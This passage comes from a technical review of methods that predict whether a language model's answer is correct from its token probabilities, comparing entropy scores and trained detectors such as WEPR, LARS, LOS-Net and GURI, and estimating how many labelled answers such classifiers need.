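Villani and colleagues computed the scores on the same answers they used to build the pool, which is a weakness of this experiment. It would be a serious flaw in a test of WEPR, which can overfit its training answers. It probably matters little for CES, because the pool barely affects the ranking.

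It may even explain why the labelled version did very slightly worse. A correct answer's tokens are in the labelled pool, and none of them has an entropy above the answer's maximum. This raises F at that maximum, which makes the correct answer score as slightly more likely to be wrong. Incorrect answers are not in the pool, so their scores are not raised in this way.

### Why labels help WEPR but not CES

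WEPR fits its weights to both correct and incorrect answers, so it learns how they differ and can ignore a feature or reverse its effect. CES has a fixed formula, and its labels determine only which answers enter the pool. CES ranks answers as well with random labels as with real ones, but WEPR would have nothing to learn from random labels.

The difference matters most when a score ranks answers in the wrong order, as perplexity did for GPT-OSS 20B on elementary word problems. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that entropy is also reversed for questions that ask for citations. A classifier trained on such answers could learn the reversed relationship, but CES couldn't with any pool, because F can't decrease.

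The CES results also suggest that most of WEPR's gain over mean entropy comes from its learned weights rather than from including the maxima. CES adds the maximum to the mean without learning any weights. Across the ten models tested on TriviaQA, this changed the AUROC by between −0.008 and +0.015 compared with mean entropy. WEPR's gains there were at least three times as large as the largest CES gain, although the models and prompts differed.

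A developer without labels could reasonably use CES instead of mean entropy, though it is only slightly better at ranking. Villani and colleagues also prove a bound on how many correct answers the pool needs, but the bound applies to the accuracy of F, not to that of a probability of correctness.

### The ceiling that confident errors set

All these methods give the same score to two answers with identical features, even if one is correct and the other is not. The best score any classifier can give from those features alone is the true share of correct answers among all answers that have them. More labels bring the classifier's score closer to that share but do not change the share.

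Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and the features distinguish only two groups, answers with low entropy and answers with high entropy.

| Group | Correct | Incorrect | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | 600 | 100 | 0.86 |
| High entropy | 100 | 200 | 0.33 |

The best possible AUROC here is 0.76, however many labels the developer has. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but the 100 confident errors get the same score as the 600 confident correct answers, so a reviewer has to check all 700 to find every confident error.

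Suppose a fraction c of a model's errors have features distributed exactly like those of correct answers. No classifier using those features can do better than chance at telling these errors from correct answers, so its AUROC can't exceed 1 − c/2. WEPR's AUROC of 0.854 on Phi-4 therefore implies that at most about 29% of that model's errors were indistinguishable from correct answers by their features. The true fraction is probably lower, because WEPR is unlikely to have separated all the other errors perfectly.

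Longer answers may not remove the ceiling. Villani and colleagues prove that the error rates of CES fall exponentially with answer length, but the proof assumes that token entropies are drawn independently, from one distribution for correct answers and another for incorrect ones. They checked the result on artificial answers made of randomly drawn tokens, and both error rates fell below 0.1% at 1,000 tokens.

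But each artificial incorrect answer mixed tokens from many real ones, so none was confidently wrong from start to finish. A real long solution can contain one confident mistake followed by a correct calculation from the wrong number. Mean entropy was far from perfect on the long mathematics and science solutions discussed earlier.

Villani and colleagues acknowledge that if the entropies in correct and incorrect answers have the same distribution, no test can distinguish them. Their example is a model trained on incorrect data. Moslonka and colleagues also warn that WEPR may miss false facts that a model has memorised.

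### How common confident errors are

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer. They selected questions that the model repeatedly answered correctly, asked them in a slightly different setting, such as a request from a child working on a school project, and collected the wrong answers.

The study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers. For each measure, the threshold was the one that best separated equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Between 10% and 40% of the incorrect answers were on the confident side of the threshold.

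These errors recurred across settings more often than chance would explain. When certainty was measured by first-token probability, 27% of the confident errors that Llama-3.1-8B made on TriviaQA in at least one of two settings occurred in both. The overlap for randomly chosen errors was about 4%.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues found a similar range later that year in *HACK* (2025). In three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 9% to 43% of the errors that a model made even though it had learned the right answer came with high certainty. They distinguish these from confident errors where the model had not learned the right answer, perhaps having memorised a false one.

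Both ranges leave out the cases where the model did not know the answer, so neither gives the share of confident errors among all errors. Those cases include memorised falsehoods, which token probabilities seem especially unlikely to reveal. The ranges were also measured on prompts that tend to cause errors, using one certainty measure at a time. A classifier with thirty features might catch some errors that a threshold on the first token's probability misses. The figures show that confident errors are common, but they cannot be used as c in the bound above.

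Evidence is mixed on whether confident wrong answers become a bigger problem as models improve. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, about 20% of wrong answers from the base version of Mistral-7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma-2-27B's certainty in its wrong answers was as high as the smaller Gemma-2-9B's, or slightly higher.

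However, Villani and colleagues found that the OpenAI models made fewer errors than the open models (21% compared with 35%), and that CES ranked the OpenAI models' answers slightly better (median AUROC 0.669 compared with 0.642). None of these experiments included a model from 2026.

Refusals cause a related problem. A model that has learned to reply "I don't know" often does so with low entropy, and *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* notes that entropy cannot distinguish such replies from confident correct answers. As models learn to admit ignorance more often, refusals will make up more of their low-entropy replies. Unlike a confident error, a refusal is easy to recognise from its text, so a developer can remove it before scoring.

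### Raising the ceiling with other information

Separating confident errors from correct answers requires information missing from the token probabilities. One source is the target model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes before it produces probabilities. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on these activations as well as on probabilities and entropies. For LLaMA2-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.811 to 0.897. When they had Gemma-7B read LLaMA2-7B's answers and took the features from Gemma-7B instead, the AUROC was 0.925. For LLaMA3-8B, the activations added only 0.013, and features from Gemma-7B did worse than LLaMA3-8B's own probabilities.

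*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 17 data sets, using the same answers and labels for each. It tested perplexity and SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden activations, but did not test a trained classifier that uses only token probabilities. On question answering, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.67 to 0.76 across four models, and SAPLMA had 0.74 to 0.81. SAPLMA uses both labels and hidden activations, while perplexity uses neither, so the gap does not show how much each contributes.

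Methods that use hidden activations did not always beat perplexity. On a multilingual reading test, perplexity beat SAPLMA for both Llama models, by 0.791 to 0.680 for the smaller one. CCS did worse than perplexity on question answering for all four models. Users of commercial services usually cannot see hidden activations, but they can run the answers through a second, open model and use its activations, as Liu and colleagues did.

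## What is gained by reading the whole sequence of probabilities?

Networks that read the token probabilities step by step rank answers much better than untrained scores do, and better still when they also receive the words. But they need thousands of labelled answers, and the main tests don't compare them with an obvious baseline, a small classifier trained on summary features.

### What averages and maxima discard

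Means, maxima and percentiles lose the order of the tokens. Suppose one four-token answer has token entropies of 1.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 bits, and another has 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.5. The mean, maximum and percentiles are the same for both answers. But the high entropy in the first may only reflect a choice between "The" and "It" as the opening word, while in the second it may reflect a choice between two surnames. Moslonka and colleagues report that WEPR can raise false alarms over wording, especially near the start of an answer. A classifier given each token's position could learn to give less weight to uncertainty in early tokens.

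WEPR also discards information about which values occurred at the same step. It takes the maximum for each rank separately, so the maximum for the top-ranked token can come from step 2 and the maximum for the second-ranked token from step 9. An answer in which both maxima occur at the same step can have identical features.

The words are missing too, as the earlier example of "big", "small" and "huge" showed.

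### LARS: the text with coded probabilities

*Do Not Design, Learn* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2024) introduced LARS (Learnable Response Scoring), an early detector that combines words with probabilities. It includes the words partly because Llama2-7b, on trivia questions, gave higher probabilities to dates than to people's names, though it was about as accurate on both. A formula based on probabilities alone would wrongly treat the dates as more likely to be correct.

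Another reason was that words can express doubt. In "The tallest building in the world might be Burj Khalifa", the word "might" signals that the answer may be wrong, even if the model gave that word a high probability.

LARS is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a small pretrained text model with 125 million parameters. Its input is the question and then the answer's tokens, each followed by a code for its probability. The code is a vector of 768 numbers, because RoBERTa represents every token by a vector of that length. LARS divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ranges that contain about equal numbers of training tokens, and gives each range its own block of positions in the vector. With eight ranges, for example, the code for a probability in the third range has equal non-zero values in positions 193 to 288 and zeros elsewhere. LARS is trained with the logistic loss on labels from GPT-3.5-turbo.

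For five open models, LARS had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.87 on TriviaQA, which was 0.12 to 0.19 higher than that of the mean log-probability. Generating five answers per question and combining their LARS scores changed the AUROC by at most 0.02.

Yaldiz and colleagues also tested the two kinds of input separately, using Llama2-7b's answers to TriviaQA.

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean log-probability, untrained | 0.697 |
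| Probabilities only, trained | 0.721 |
| Question and answer text only, trained | 0.750 |
| Text and probabilities, trained | 0.851 |

A classifier trained on the probabilities alone scored only 0.024 higher than the untrained mean. One trained on the text alone did better, although the text contains no direct measure of the model's uncertainty. Training on both did much better than training on either alone, so the text and the probabilities each contain information that the other lacks.

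The test may understate how well probabilities alone predict correctness. The version without text was a small network with two hidden layers instead of a pretrained transformer. Like LARS, it also received probabilities only for the tokens in the answer, not for alternative tokens.

### LOS-Net: the distribution at every step

Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* that the chosen token can have the same probability in very different distributions. If that probability is 0.5, the other half may belong to a single token or to fifty tokens with 0.01 each. The entropy is 1 bit in the first case and 3.8 bits in the second. A chosen token with a probability of 0.1 could be the most likely token in a very flat distribution or the second most likely, behind a token with 0.9.

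Since entropy ignores which token the model drew, their detector, LOS-Net, uses both the distribution and the chosen token:

1. At each step, it sorts the probabilities from highest to lowest and keeps the top K.
2. It finds the chosen token's rank in the whole vocabulary and rescales it to a number r between −1 and 1. It then combines r with the token's probability p in the vector p × r × w₁ + p × w₂, where training sets the vectors w₁ and w₂.
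3. It joins this vector to the sorted probabilities and passes the sequence to a transformer with about 1 million parameters. The transformer also receives a code for each position, so it can use the order of the steps.
4. It converts the transformer's output into one score for the whole answer.

Sorting lets the same network process models with different vocabularies. It also removes the words, which Bar-Shalom and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

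LOS-Net can provably approximate a broad family of formulas, including the mean, minimum and maximum probability. These formulas add up a score for each token, counting only the tokens that pass a threshold. The proof is about what the network can represent, so it doesn't guarantee that training on a limited number of labels will find the best formula.

They tested LOS-Net on three tasks: HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts; IMDB, where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative; and Movies, where it names the actor who played a role. Each cell below gives the AUROC of the best untrained score, then of a transformer trained only on the chosen tokens' probabilities and ranks, then of LOS-Net.

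| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.630 → 0.697 → 0.729 | 0.670 → 0.667 → 0.726 | 0.675 → 0.693 → 0.737 |
| IMDB | 0.620 → 0.896 → 0.947 | 0.730 → 0.855 → 0.906 | 0.748 → 0.877 → 0.882 |
| Movies | 0.660 → 0.679 → 0.722 | 0.750 → 0.759 → 0.774 | 0.742 → 0.774 → 0.880 |

LOS-Net did best in all nine cases. Adding the distributions raised the AUROC by 0.005 to 0.106, with a median of 0.044. The gains over untrained scores were largest on IMDB. The answer there is one of two fixed labels, so perhaps only one or two tokens matter, and a trained network can learn where to find them.

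These comparisons vary which probabilities the network receives but not their order, so they do not show how much the order helps. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tried a simpler network on the chosen tokens, and the transformer beat it in only five of the nine cases. The extra information therefore seems to matter more than the type of network.

LOS-Net normally uses the top 1,000 tokens, far more than any commercial service returns, but reducing this number to 10 changed the AUROC only slightly. Training LOS-Net for the Mistral and Llama models took between 4 and 18 minutes on one graphics card.

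*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) takes a similar approach with the top 20 log-probabilities. Its 5-million-parameter detector uses a recurrent network, which processes the sequence one step at a time, in both directions. Across ten groups of tasks, it matched or beat Lettuce, a text-based detector about thirty times its size.

### GURI: the words in competition

In October 2026, Goldshtein and colleagues extended LOS-Net with codes for the competing tokens. They call the result GURI, for Graybox Uncertainty Representations with Identity.

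At each step, GURI takes the ten most likely tokens and splits the text of each into pieces with one fixed tokenizer. Each piece has a fixed list of 3,072 random numbers. GURI averages the lists for a token's pieces and rescales the resulting vector to length 1. The same text therefore gets the same vector whichever model produced it, which makes it easier to use the detector on another model.

A small network then turns each token's code and log-probability into a single number. A second network does the same for the token in the answer. LOS-Net's transformer receives these numbers in place of the original probabilities.

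The table compares GURI with LOS-Net on three sets of factual questions. The figures for the open models (Ministral 3 8B, Gemma 4 12B and Llama 3.2 3B) are averages. Of the three sets, only Natural Questions came with a passage containing relevant information.

| Questions | Open models: best untrained score | Open models: LOS-Net | Open models: GURI | GPT-4.1: LOS-Net | GPT-4.1: GURI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
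| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.751 | 0.825 | 0.642 | 0.701 |
| Natural Questions | 0.559 | 0.648 | 0.749 | 0.655 | 0.736 |
| TriviaQA | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.799 | 0.725 | 0.718 |
| Mean | 0.602 | 0.721 | 0.791 | 0.674 | 0.718 |

GURI beat LOS-Net in all nine combinations of open model and question set, by 0.02 to 0.12. On GPT-4.1, its average lead was smaller, and it did slightly worse than LOS-Net on TriviaQA.

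The GPT-4.1 results are a better guide than the open-model results for users of commercial services. For the open models, Goldshtein and colleagues rescaled the log-probabilities at each step using the mean and standard deviation over the whole vocabulary, which commercial services do not reveal.

### Why random codes work

Goldshtein and colleagues expected codes with meaning to work better than random ones. To test this, they replaced the random numbers with embeddings from Phi-4-mini, a small language model. Embeddings are vectors that a model learns for its tokens, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. The AUROC fell in all nine cases, by 0.002 to 0.032. They had rescaled the random codes to length 1 but did not rescale the embeddings, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, GURI clearly does not need codes with meaning.

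This result fits poorly with the example of "big", "small" and "huge". With random codes, "big" is no more similar to "huge" than to "small". GURI can learn that a choice between "big" and "huge" is harmless only from the labels of training answers where both tokens were candidates. GURI also reduces each token to a single number before comparing it with the other candidates. A version that kept 256 numbers per token did not do consistently better.

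The gain may therefore come more from individual tokens than from the relationship between competing words. For example, errors may be more common when the candidates include years.

Goldshtein and colleagues also retrained GURI with some of the codes removed. Without codes for the tokens in the answer, it did as well as the full version or slightly better. With only those codes, its AUROC was 0.005 to 0.03 lower, though still above LOS-Net's. The rejected alternatives therefore contain most of the useful information about words. But they can also reveal the subject, since a list of competing years suggests that the question asks for a date.

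### Uncertainty or subject matter?

A detector that receives words as input might learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong instead of how uncertain the model is about a particular answer. Suppose a model answers 100 geography questions, 90 of them correctly, and 100 questions about dates, 40 of them correctly. A classifier that scores every geography answer at 0.9 and every date at 0.4 is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.77. But it cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones within either subject, where its AUROC is 0.5.

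Words can also help a detector interpret the probabilities. LARS could learn that a probability of 0.8 is weaker evidence of a correct answer for a date than for a name. Both uses raise the overall AUROC, so readers cannot tell them apart from that figure alone.

The LARS experiment suggests that both happen. The text-only version reached an AUROC of 0.750. RoBERTa is probably too small to know most trivia answers, so much of that performance likely comes from recognising kinds of questions and phrasings. But adding the probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.101, so LARS does not rely on subject matter alone.

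Shapiro and colleagues ran a similar check by training a text classifier on the same data as their detector. They concluded that the detector's advantage came from the log-probabilities and not from its training data. The detector receives no words, which limits what it can learn directly about topics, although some topics may have recognisable patterns of probability.

Goldshtein and colleagues kept the probabilities in every version of GURI they tested, so their experiments do not show how well it would predict correctness from the words alone. Some of GURI's gain may also come from recognising refusals, since their string-matching labels usually count a refusal as incorrect.

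Such shortcuts may be common. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) introduces a measure of how much a detector's performance comes from cues in the question, and finds strong cues of this kind in many existing benchmarks. When it controls for them, the part of the performance that reflects the model's own awareness of what it knows is much smaller than earlier work had reported.

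This shortcut may not matter to a developer whose future questions resemble the training questions. If the model often gets dates wrong, a reviewer should check dates first, whatever the reason for the errors. The shortcut becomes a problem when the mix of questions changes, or when all the questions are about one subject. A simple test is to compute the AUROC separately for each kind of question.

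### The cost in labels

WEPR has 31 parameters, while GURI has about 2.4 million in its two small networks alone and more in its transformer. Goldshtein and colleagues trained GURI on about 8,000 labelled answers for each combination of model and question set, and used about 2,000 more to decide when to stop training. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LOS-Net on 10,000 answers per task.

Labelling takes little work if the questions have reference answers and a rule can mark the model's answers against them. If a person needs one minute per answer, 10,000 labels take 167 hours, and a new target model may require a new set of labels. LARS may need fewer labels because it starts from a pretrained text model. It beat the best untrained score with 1,000 labelled questions.

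It is unclear whether the larger detectors are worth the extra labels. Neither Bar-Shalom and colleagues nor Goldshtein and colleagues used a classifier trained on summary features as a baseline. Their detectors clearly outperform untrained scores, but training a much simpler classifier would also produce part of that gain.

Results from separate experiments cannot show what is gained by reading the whole sequence. On TriviaQA, WEPR had an AUROC of 0.858 for an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model from 2024, while GURI had 0.760 for a newer Ministral of the same size. But Moslonka and colleagues tested WEPR on short answers marked by another language model, whereas Goldshtein and colleagues, who tested GURI, forced every answer from the open models to run to 100 tokens and marked it by string matching.

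A developer with several thousand labelled answers can train one classifier on the whole sequence of probabilities and another on summary features, then compare them on the same held-out answers. With only a few hundred labels, the classifier that uses summary features is the safer choice.

### Signals from inside the model

Open-weight models have useful internal signals besides hidden activations. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, used attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over the text so far. Across five models and five data sets, a score based on it had an average AUROC of 0.736 without any labels, compared with 0.646 for token entropy. With 30,000 training examples per data set, a classifier using attention entropy reached 0.867 on new questions from the same sets, and one using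 hidden activations reached 0.868. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities and computed entropies from them. Features from the inner layers ranked answers better than those from the final layer, although the final layer's entropy was one of the most important single features. But LARS, which does not require access to a model's internals, beat the hidden-activation classifier SAPLMA for all five models on TriviaQA, with the same amount of labelled data. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested three detectors that use internals on Scientist QA, whose questions a model can get wrong even when it has learned the relevant facts. The detectors' AUROCs were only 0.57 to 0.66.

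## How many labelled answers are needed before the score ranks answers well?

One or two hundred labelled answers can be enough for a small classifier to start ranking answers better than a single untrained score does. A classifier with about thirty features needs closer to a thousand, or several thousand if the target model is rarely wrong. Few researchers have measured how ranking improves as the number of labels grows, so these estimates rest partly on statistical theory.

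### Published learning curves

Moslonka and colleagues call hundreds to thousands of labelled answers realistic for WEPR, but they plotted its AUROC only against the number of token ranks, not the number of labels.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) comes closest to providing a learning curve for such a classifier. It studies agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps and can use tools such as web search. Labels are hard to collect here because each one requires a complete run of the agent. The classifier is a logistic regression on 48 features of a run, most of them computed from token log-probabilities. The features describe the first and last steps, the variation within a step, the change from one step to the next, and the length of the run.

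Zhang and colleagues trained the logistic regression on 100 to 400 runs on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and compared it with five methods that are more flexible. Two were small neural networks that read the raw log-probabilities in order, and the other three used the same 48 features as the regression. Across these training sizes, the logistic regression had a lower average error than the other methods, and its results varied much less. In the main SimpleQA test, a version that kept about 14 of the features had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.699 for the average token confidence in the last step.

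*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) applied the same method to agents that write Bash commands (200 tasks), SQL database queries (1,014 tasks) and Python programs (971 tasks). Each round of testing used four fifths of the tasks for training. The table compares the 48 features with a single feature, the overall token log-probability. The third column gives the approximate number of agent runs in the training set with the rarer outcome, success or failure.

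| Tasks | Model | Training runs with the rarer outcome | AUROC, one feature | AUROC, 48 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | Qwen 14B | 54 | 0.627 | 0.743 |
| | Qwen 7B | 48 | 0.510 | 0.575 |
| | DeepSeek 6.7B | 36 | 0.482 | 0.698 |
| SQL | Qwen 14B | 233 | 0.624 | 0.743 |
| | Qwen 7B | 264 | 0.702 | 0.800 |
| | DeepSeek 6.7B | 406 | 0.454 | 0.726 |
| Python | Qwen 14B | 381 | 0.555 | 0.655 |
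| | Qwen 7B | 367 | 0.509 | 0.684 |
| | DeepSeek 6.7B | 277 | 0.520 | 0.645 |

The classifier using all 48 features ranked runs better than a single score in all nine cases, even on Bash, where it had only about one run with the rarer outcome per feature. The table shows that 160 labelled runs can be enough to improve on a weak single score. It can't show how ranking improves as labels are added, because the three kinds of task differ in more than the number of labelled runs.

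LARS, which reads the words of an answer along with their probabilities, needs more labelled answers. Yaldiz and colleagues found that it beat the best untrained method they compared it with when trained on answers to 1,000 questions, and that it was still improving at the largest training set they tried. But they sampled six answers to each question and labelled every distinct one, so 1,000 questions required up to 6,000 labels.

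Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, fine-tuned a language model to judge whether an answer is correct, using between 200 and about 20,000 graded answers. With about 1,000, it outperformed both asking the model directly and comparing ten sampled answers. Performance kept rising with more data, but more slowly after about 5,000, and 1,000 answers worked almost as well as 20,000. This predictor builds on what a language model of 7 or 13 billion parameters has already learned about questions and answers, so these results may not apply to a logistic regression trained from scratch on token probabilities alone.

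The smallest label counts come from classifiers that use hidden activations. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduced GPT-2's activations to five dimensions and scored each answer by its distance from the average correct answer and the average incorrect one. The AUROC was 0.60 with 5 labels, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. They describe 25 labels as recovering 90% of the full-data AUROC. Because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, the improvement over 0.5 is more informative, and 25 labels achieve about 73% of the improvement that 100 labels do.

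Cho and colleagues worked under favourable conditions. They used TruthfulQA, which supplies correct and incorrect answers to each question, so they did not have to wait for the model to make mistakes. Activations were also far more informative than probabilities on these questions, where token entropy had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.52 for the four models they compared.

Two other methods that use a model's internals also kept most of their performance with fewer labels. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) reports only a marginal loss when the number of labelled samples falls from 256 to 128, and a somewhat larger one at 64. Ostmeier and colleagues found that their attention-entropy classifier's performance stayed stable with 20% of its training data.

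### Why the rarer label matters most

A classifier learns how correct and incorrect answers differ, so it needs enough examples of both. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 labelled answers contain about 50 errors, and the classifier has only those 50 examples to learn from when identifying errors.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the features are independent of each other and follow bell curves with the same spread for correct and incorrect answers. Let D be the distance between the centres of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. A classifier built from the exact centres would have an AUROC of Φ(D/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, a D of 1.19 gives an AUROC of 0.80.

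A real classifier has to estimate the centres from c correct and i incorrect labelled answers. With p features, the separation it achieves on new answers is roughly

D′ = D² / √(D² + p × (1/c + 1/i))

The term in brackets is the penalty for having few labels. With 950 correct answers and 50 errors, it is 0.0211. Doubling the number of errors to 100 lowers it to 0.0111, while doubling the number of correct answers to 1,900 lowers it only to 0.0205.

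The next table applies the formula to three cases. In two, the classifier has 30 features and could reach an AUROC of 0.80 with unlimited labels. In the other, it has only five features, which give it less information, so it could reach only 0.78.

| Labelled answers | 30 features, model wrong 25% of the time | 5 features, model wrong 25% of the time | 30 features, model wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
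| 100 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 400 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

With 30 features, 1,000 labels from a model that is wrong 5% of the time are about as useful as 250 from a model that is wrong 25% of the time. The smaller set of features is better until the developer has a little over 400 labels, after which the larger set is better.

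These figures are only a rough guide, because real entropy features overlap heavily and do not follow bell curves, and a logistic regression must also learn how the features relate to each other. The formula does explain why better target models make the developer's work harder. When a model makes fewer mistakes, the developer must label more answers to find each one.

Sometimes "correct" is the rarer label. For example, DeepSeek succeeded on the Bash tasks only 22.5% of the time.

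### The rule of ten errors per feature

A traditional rule in medical statistics is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each feature in a logistic regression. WEPR has 30 features when it uses 15 token ranks, so it would need 300 errors under this rule. A model that is wrong 25% of the time produces 300 errors in 1,200 answers, and one that is wrong 5% of the time produces them in 6,000. The five features for multiple-choice questions described earlier would need only 50 errors, which means 200 answers at the 25% error rate and 1,000 at the 5% rate.

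The rule is easy to apply but has weak support. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion for binary logistic regression analysis* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) found that the results of the simulations behind such rules can be dominated by a few unusual data sets in which the features separate the two outcomes perfectly. *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models* (van Smeden, Moons and colleagues, 2019) found no strong relation between the number of cases per feature and performance on new data. The number of features, the total sample size and the share of cases with the rarer outcome together predicted performance better than that ratio did.

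Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, replaced the fixed ratio with a calculation. Their criterion for limiting overfitting is

n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

Here n is the number of labelled answers and p is the number of candidate features. R² is the Cox–Snell measure of how much better the features fit the labels than a constant probability does. S is the number the fitted weights would have to be multiplied by to suit new data. Riley and colleagues recommend an S of at least 0.9, which means the weights would have to shrink by no more than 10%.

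A developer does not know R² in advance but can estimate it from the AUROC that similar classifiers have achieved. The next table gives these estimates for 30 features, assuming that the scores follow bell curves with equal spread.

| Model's error rate | Expected AUROC | R² | Labels by this criterion | Errors per feature | Labels by the rule of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.21 | 1,140 | 9.5 | 1,200 |
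| 25% | 0.70 | 0.09 | 2,740 | 23 | 1,200 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 4,180 | 7 | 6,000 |

In the first case, the two methods give nearly the same number of labels. In the second, the features are less informative, and the rule of ten gives less than half the number that the calculation does. This matters for factual questions, where untrained scores often have an AUROC below 0.70. In the third case, the rule gives a higher number than necessary.

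Both methods call for more labels than ranking alone needs. If all the weights are 10% too large, the scores are too extreme but the answers stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. The criterion mainly helps keep the probabilities accurate, which the next section covers. In the simplified model above, using 400 labels instead of 1,140 lowers the AUROC by only about 0.02 when the target model is wrong 25% of the time.

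### Fewer features and regularisation

The easiest way to reduce the number of labels needed is to use fewer features. WEPR does about as well with 10 token ranks, which give it 20 features instead of 30, so by the rule of ten it needs 200 errors instead of 300.

Extra features can make a classifier worse when labels are limited. Cho and colleagues kept the number of labels fixed and varied how many dimensions of the hidden activations their classifier used. For GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.758 with three dimensions to 0.621 with 32. For Qwen2.5-14B, where the signal was much stronger, it fell only from 0.951 to 0.939.

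Regularisation, the penalty on large weights, has a similar effect, but the developer doesn't have to choose features by hand. A ridge penalty grows with the square of each weight and shrinks all the weights while keeping every feature. A lasso penalty grows with the absolute size of each weight and sets many weights to exactly zero.

Zhang and colleagues compared the lasso and ridge versions on eight sets of tasks, with 165 to 500 runs in each. The lasso had a higher AUROC on seven of them, and the median gain was 0.024. The gain was largest on GAIA, the smallest set, which tests general-purpose assistants. There the lasso kept about five of the 48 features and had an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.620 for the ridge version, which used all 48.

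With more labels, the extra features became useful. When Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from seven sets, all 48 features together gave an AUROC of 0.843, higher than any smaller combination they tried. The ten features that describe variation within a step were close behind, reaching 0.828 alone. The pooled figures are higher than those for most individual sets, probably in part because the classifier could recognise runs from the harder sets.

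When a developer uses the lasso, the p in Riley and colleagues' formula should count every candidate feature, not only the ones the lasso keeps. The lasso chooses features with the same labels it uses to fit their weights, so it can keep a feature that looks useful only by chance. On GAIA, p is therefore 48 rather than five.

The best penalty strength depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues tried 15 values and chose among them by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. With very few labels, that choice is unreliable, and a moderately strong penalty is safer than none. Moslonka and colleagues fitted WEPR without a penalty, so a developer with 100 or 200 labels should not copy that part of their method.

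A flexible classifier seems to add little even with many labels. Ostmeier and colleagues found that logistic regression did about as well as boosted decision trees and a neural network on their attention features.

### Several answers to one question

A developer can get more labels with almost no human work by sampling several answers to each question and having a rule or another model mark them against the same reference answer. But these extra labels are less informative than the same number of labels on different questions.

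Suppose a developer samples six answers to a question the model can't answer, such as who designed a particular bridge. All six will probably be wrong and have similar token probabilities, so labelling all of them gives the classifier little more information than labelling one.

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. If each of Q questions has m answers, and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two answers to the same question, the answers are worth about

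Q × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent labels. Six answers to each of 1,000 questions are worth about 3,000 independent labels if ρ is 0.2, about 1,700 if it is 0.5 and 1,200 if it is 0.8. However many answers the developer samples, the total cannot exceed Q/ρ, which is 2,000 if ρ is 0.5. The formula applies strictly to estimating an average, such as the model's accuracy, so for a classifier it is only an approximation.

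Repeated answers to a question are most useful when some are correct and others are wrong. If a model answers a question correctly three times and incorrectly three times, the subject and difficulty are the same for all six answers, so a classifier cannot separate them by recognising the type of question. It has to use what differs between the answers, including their probabilities. A developer who can pay for 1,000 human judgements should still usually spend them on 1,000 different questions. If labels are almost free, sampling more answers per question does no harm as long as the developer keeps all answers to a question in the same data split.

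A developer who tests on several answers per question should estimate the uncertainty in the result by resampling whole questions. Resampling individual answers would treat answers to the same question as independent and make the result look more precise than it is. Yaldiz and colleagues trained LARS on several answers per question but tested it on only the most likely answer to each, so their test set had one label per question.

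### Choosing which answers to label

Since errors are usually the scarce resource, a developer can look for them among the answers with high mean entropy, which needs no labels.

Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and mean entropy ranks its answers with an AUROC of 0.75. A random sample of 1,000 answers contains about 50 errors. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the 20% of answers with the highest mean entropy contain about half of all the errors, so their error rate is about 13%. Labelling 1,000 answers from that group yields about 130 errors, compared with about 50 from the random sample.

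A classifier trained only on the high-entropy fifth has no low-entropy examples, so it cannot learn what distinguishes confident errors from confident correct answers, and it has to extrapolate to the other four fifths. As a compromise, the developer can draw half of the answers at random and half from the high-entropy fifth, which yields about 90 errors in 1,000 answers.

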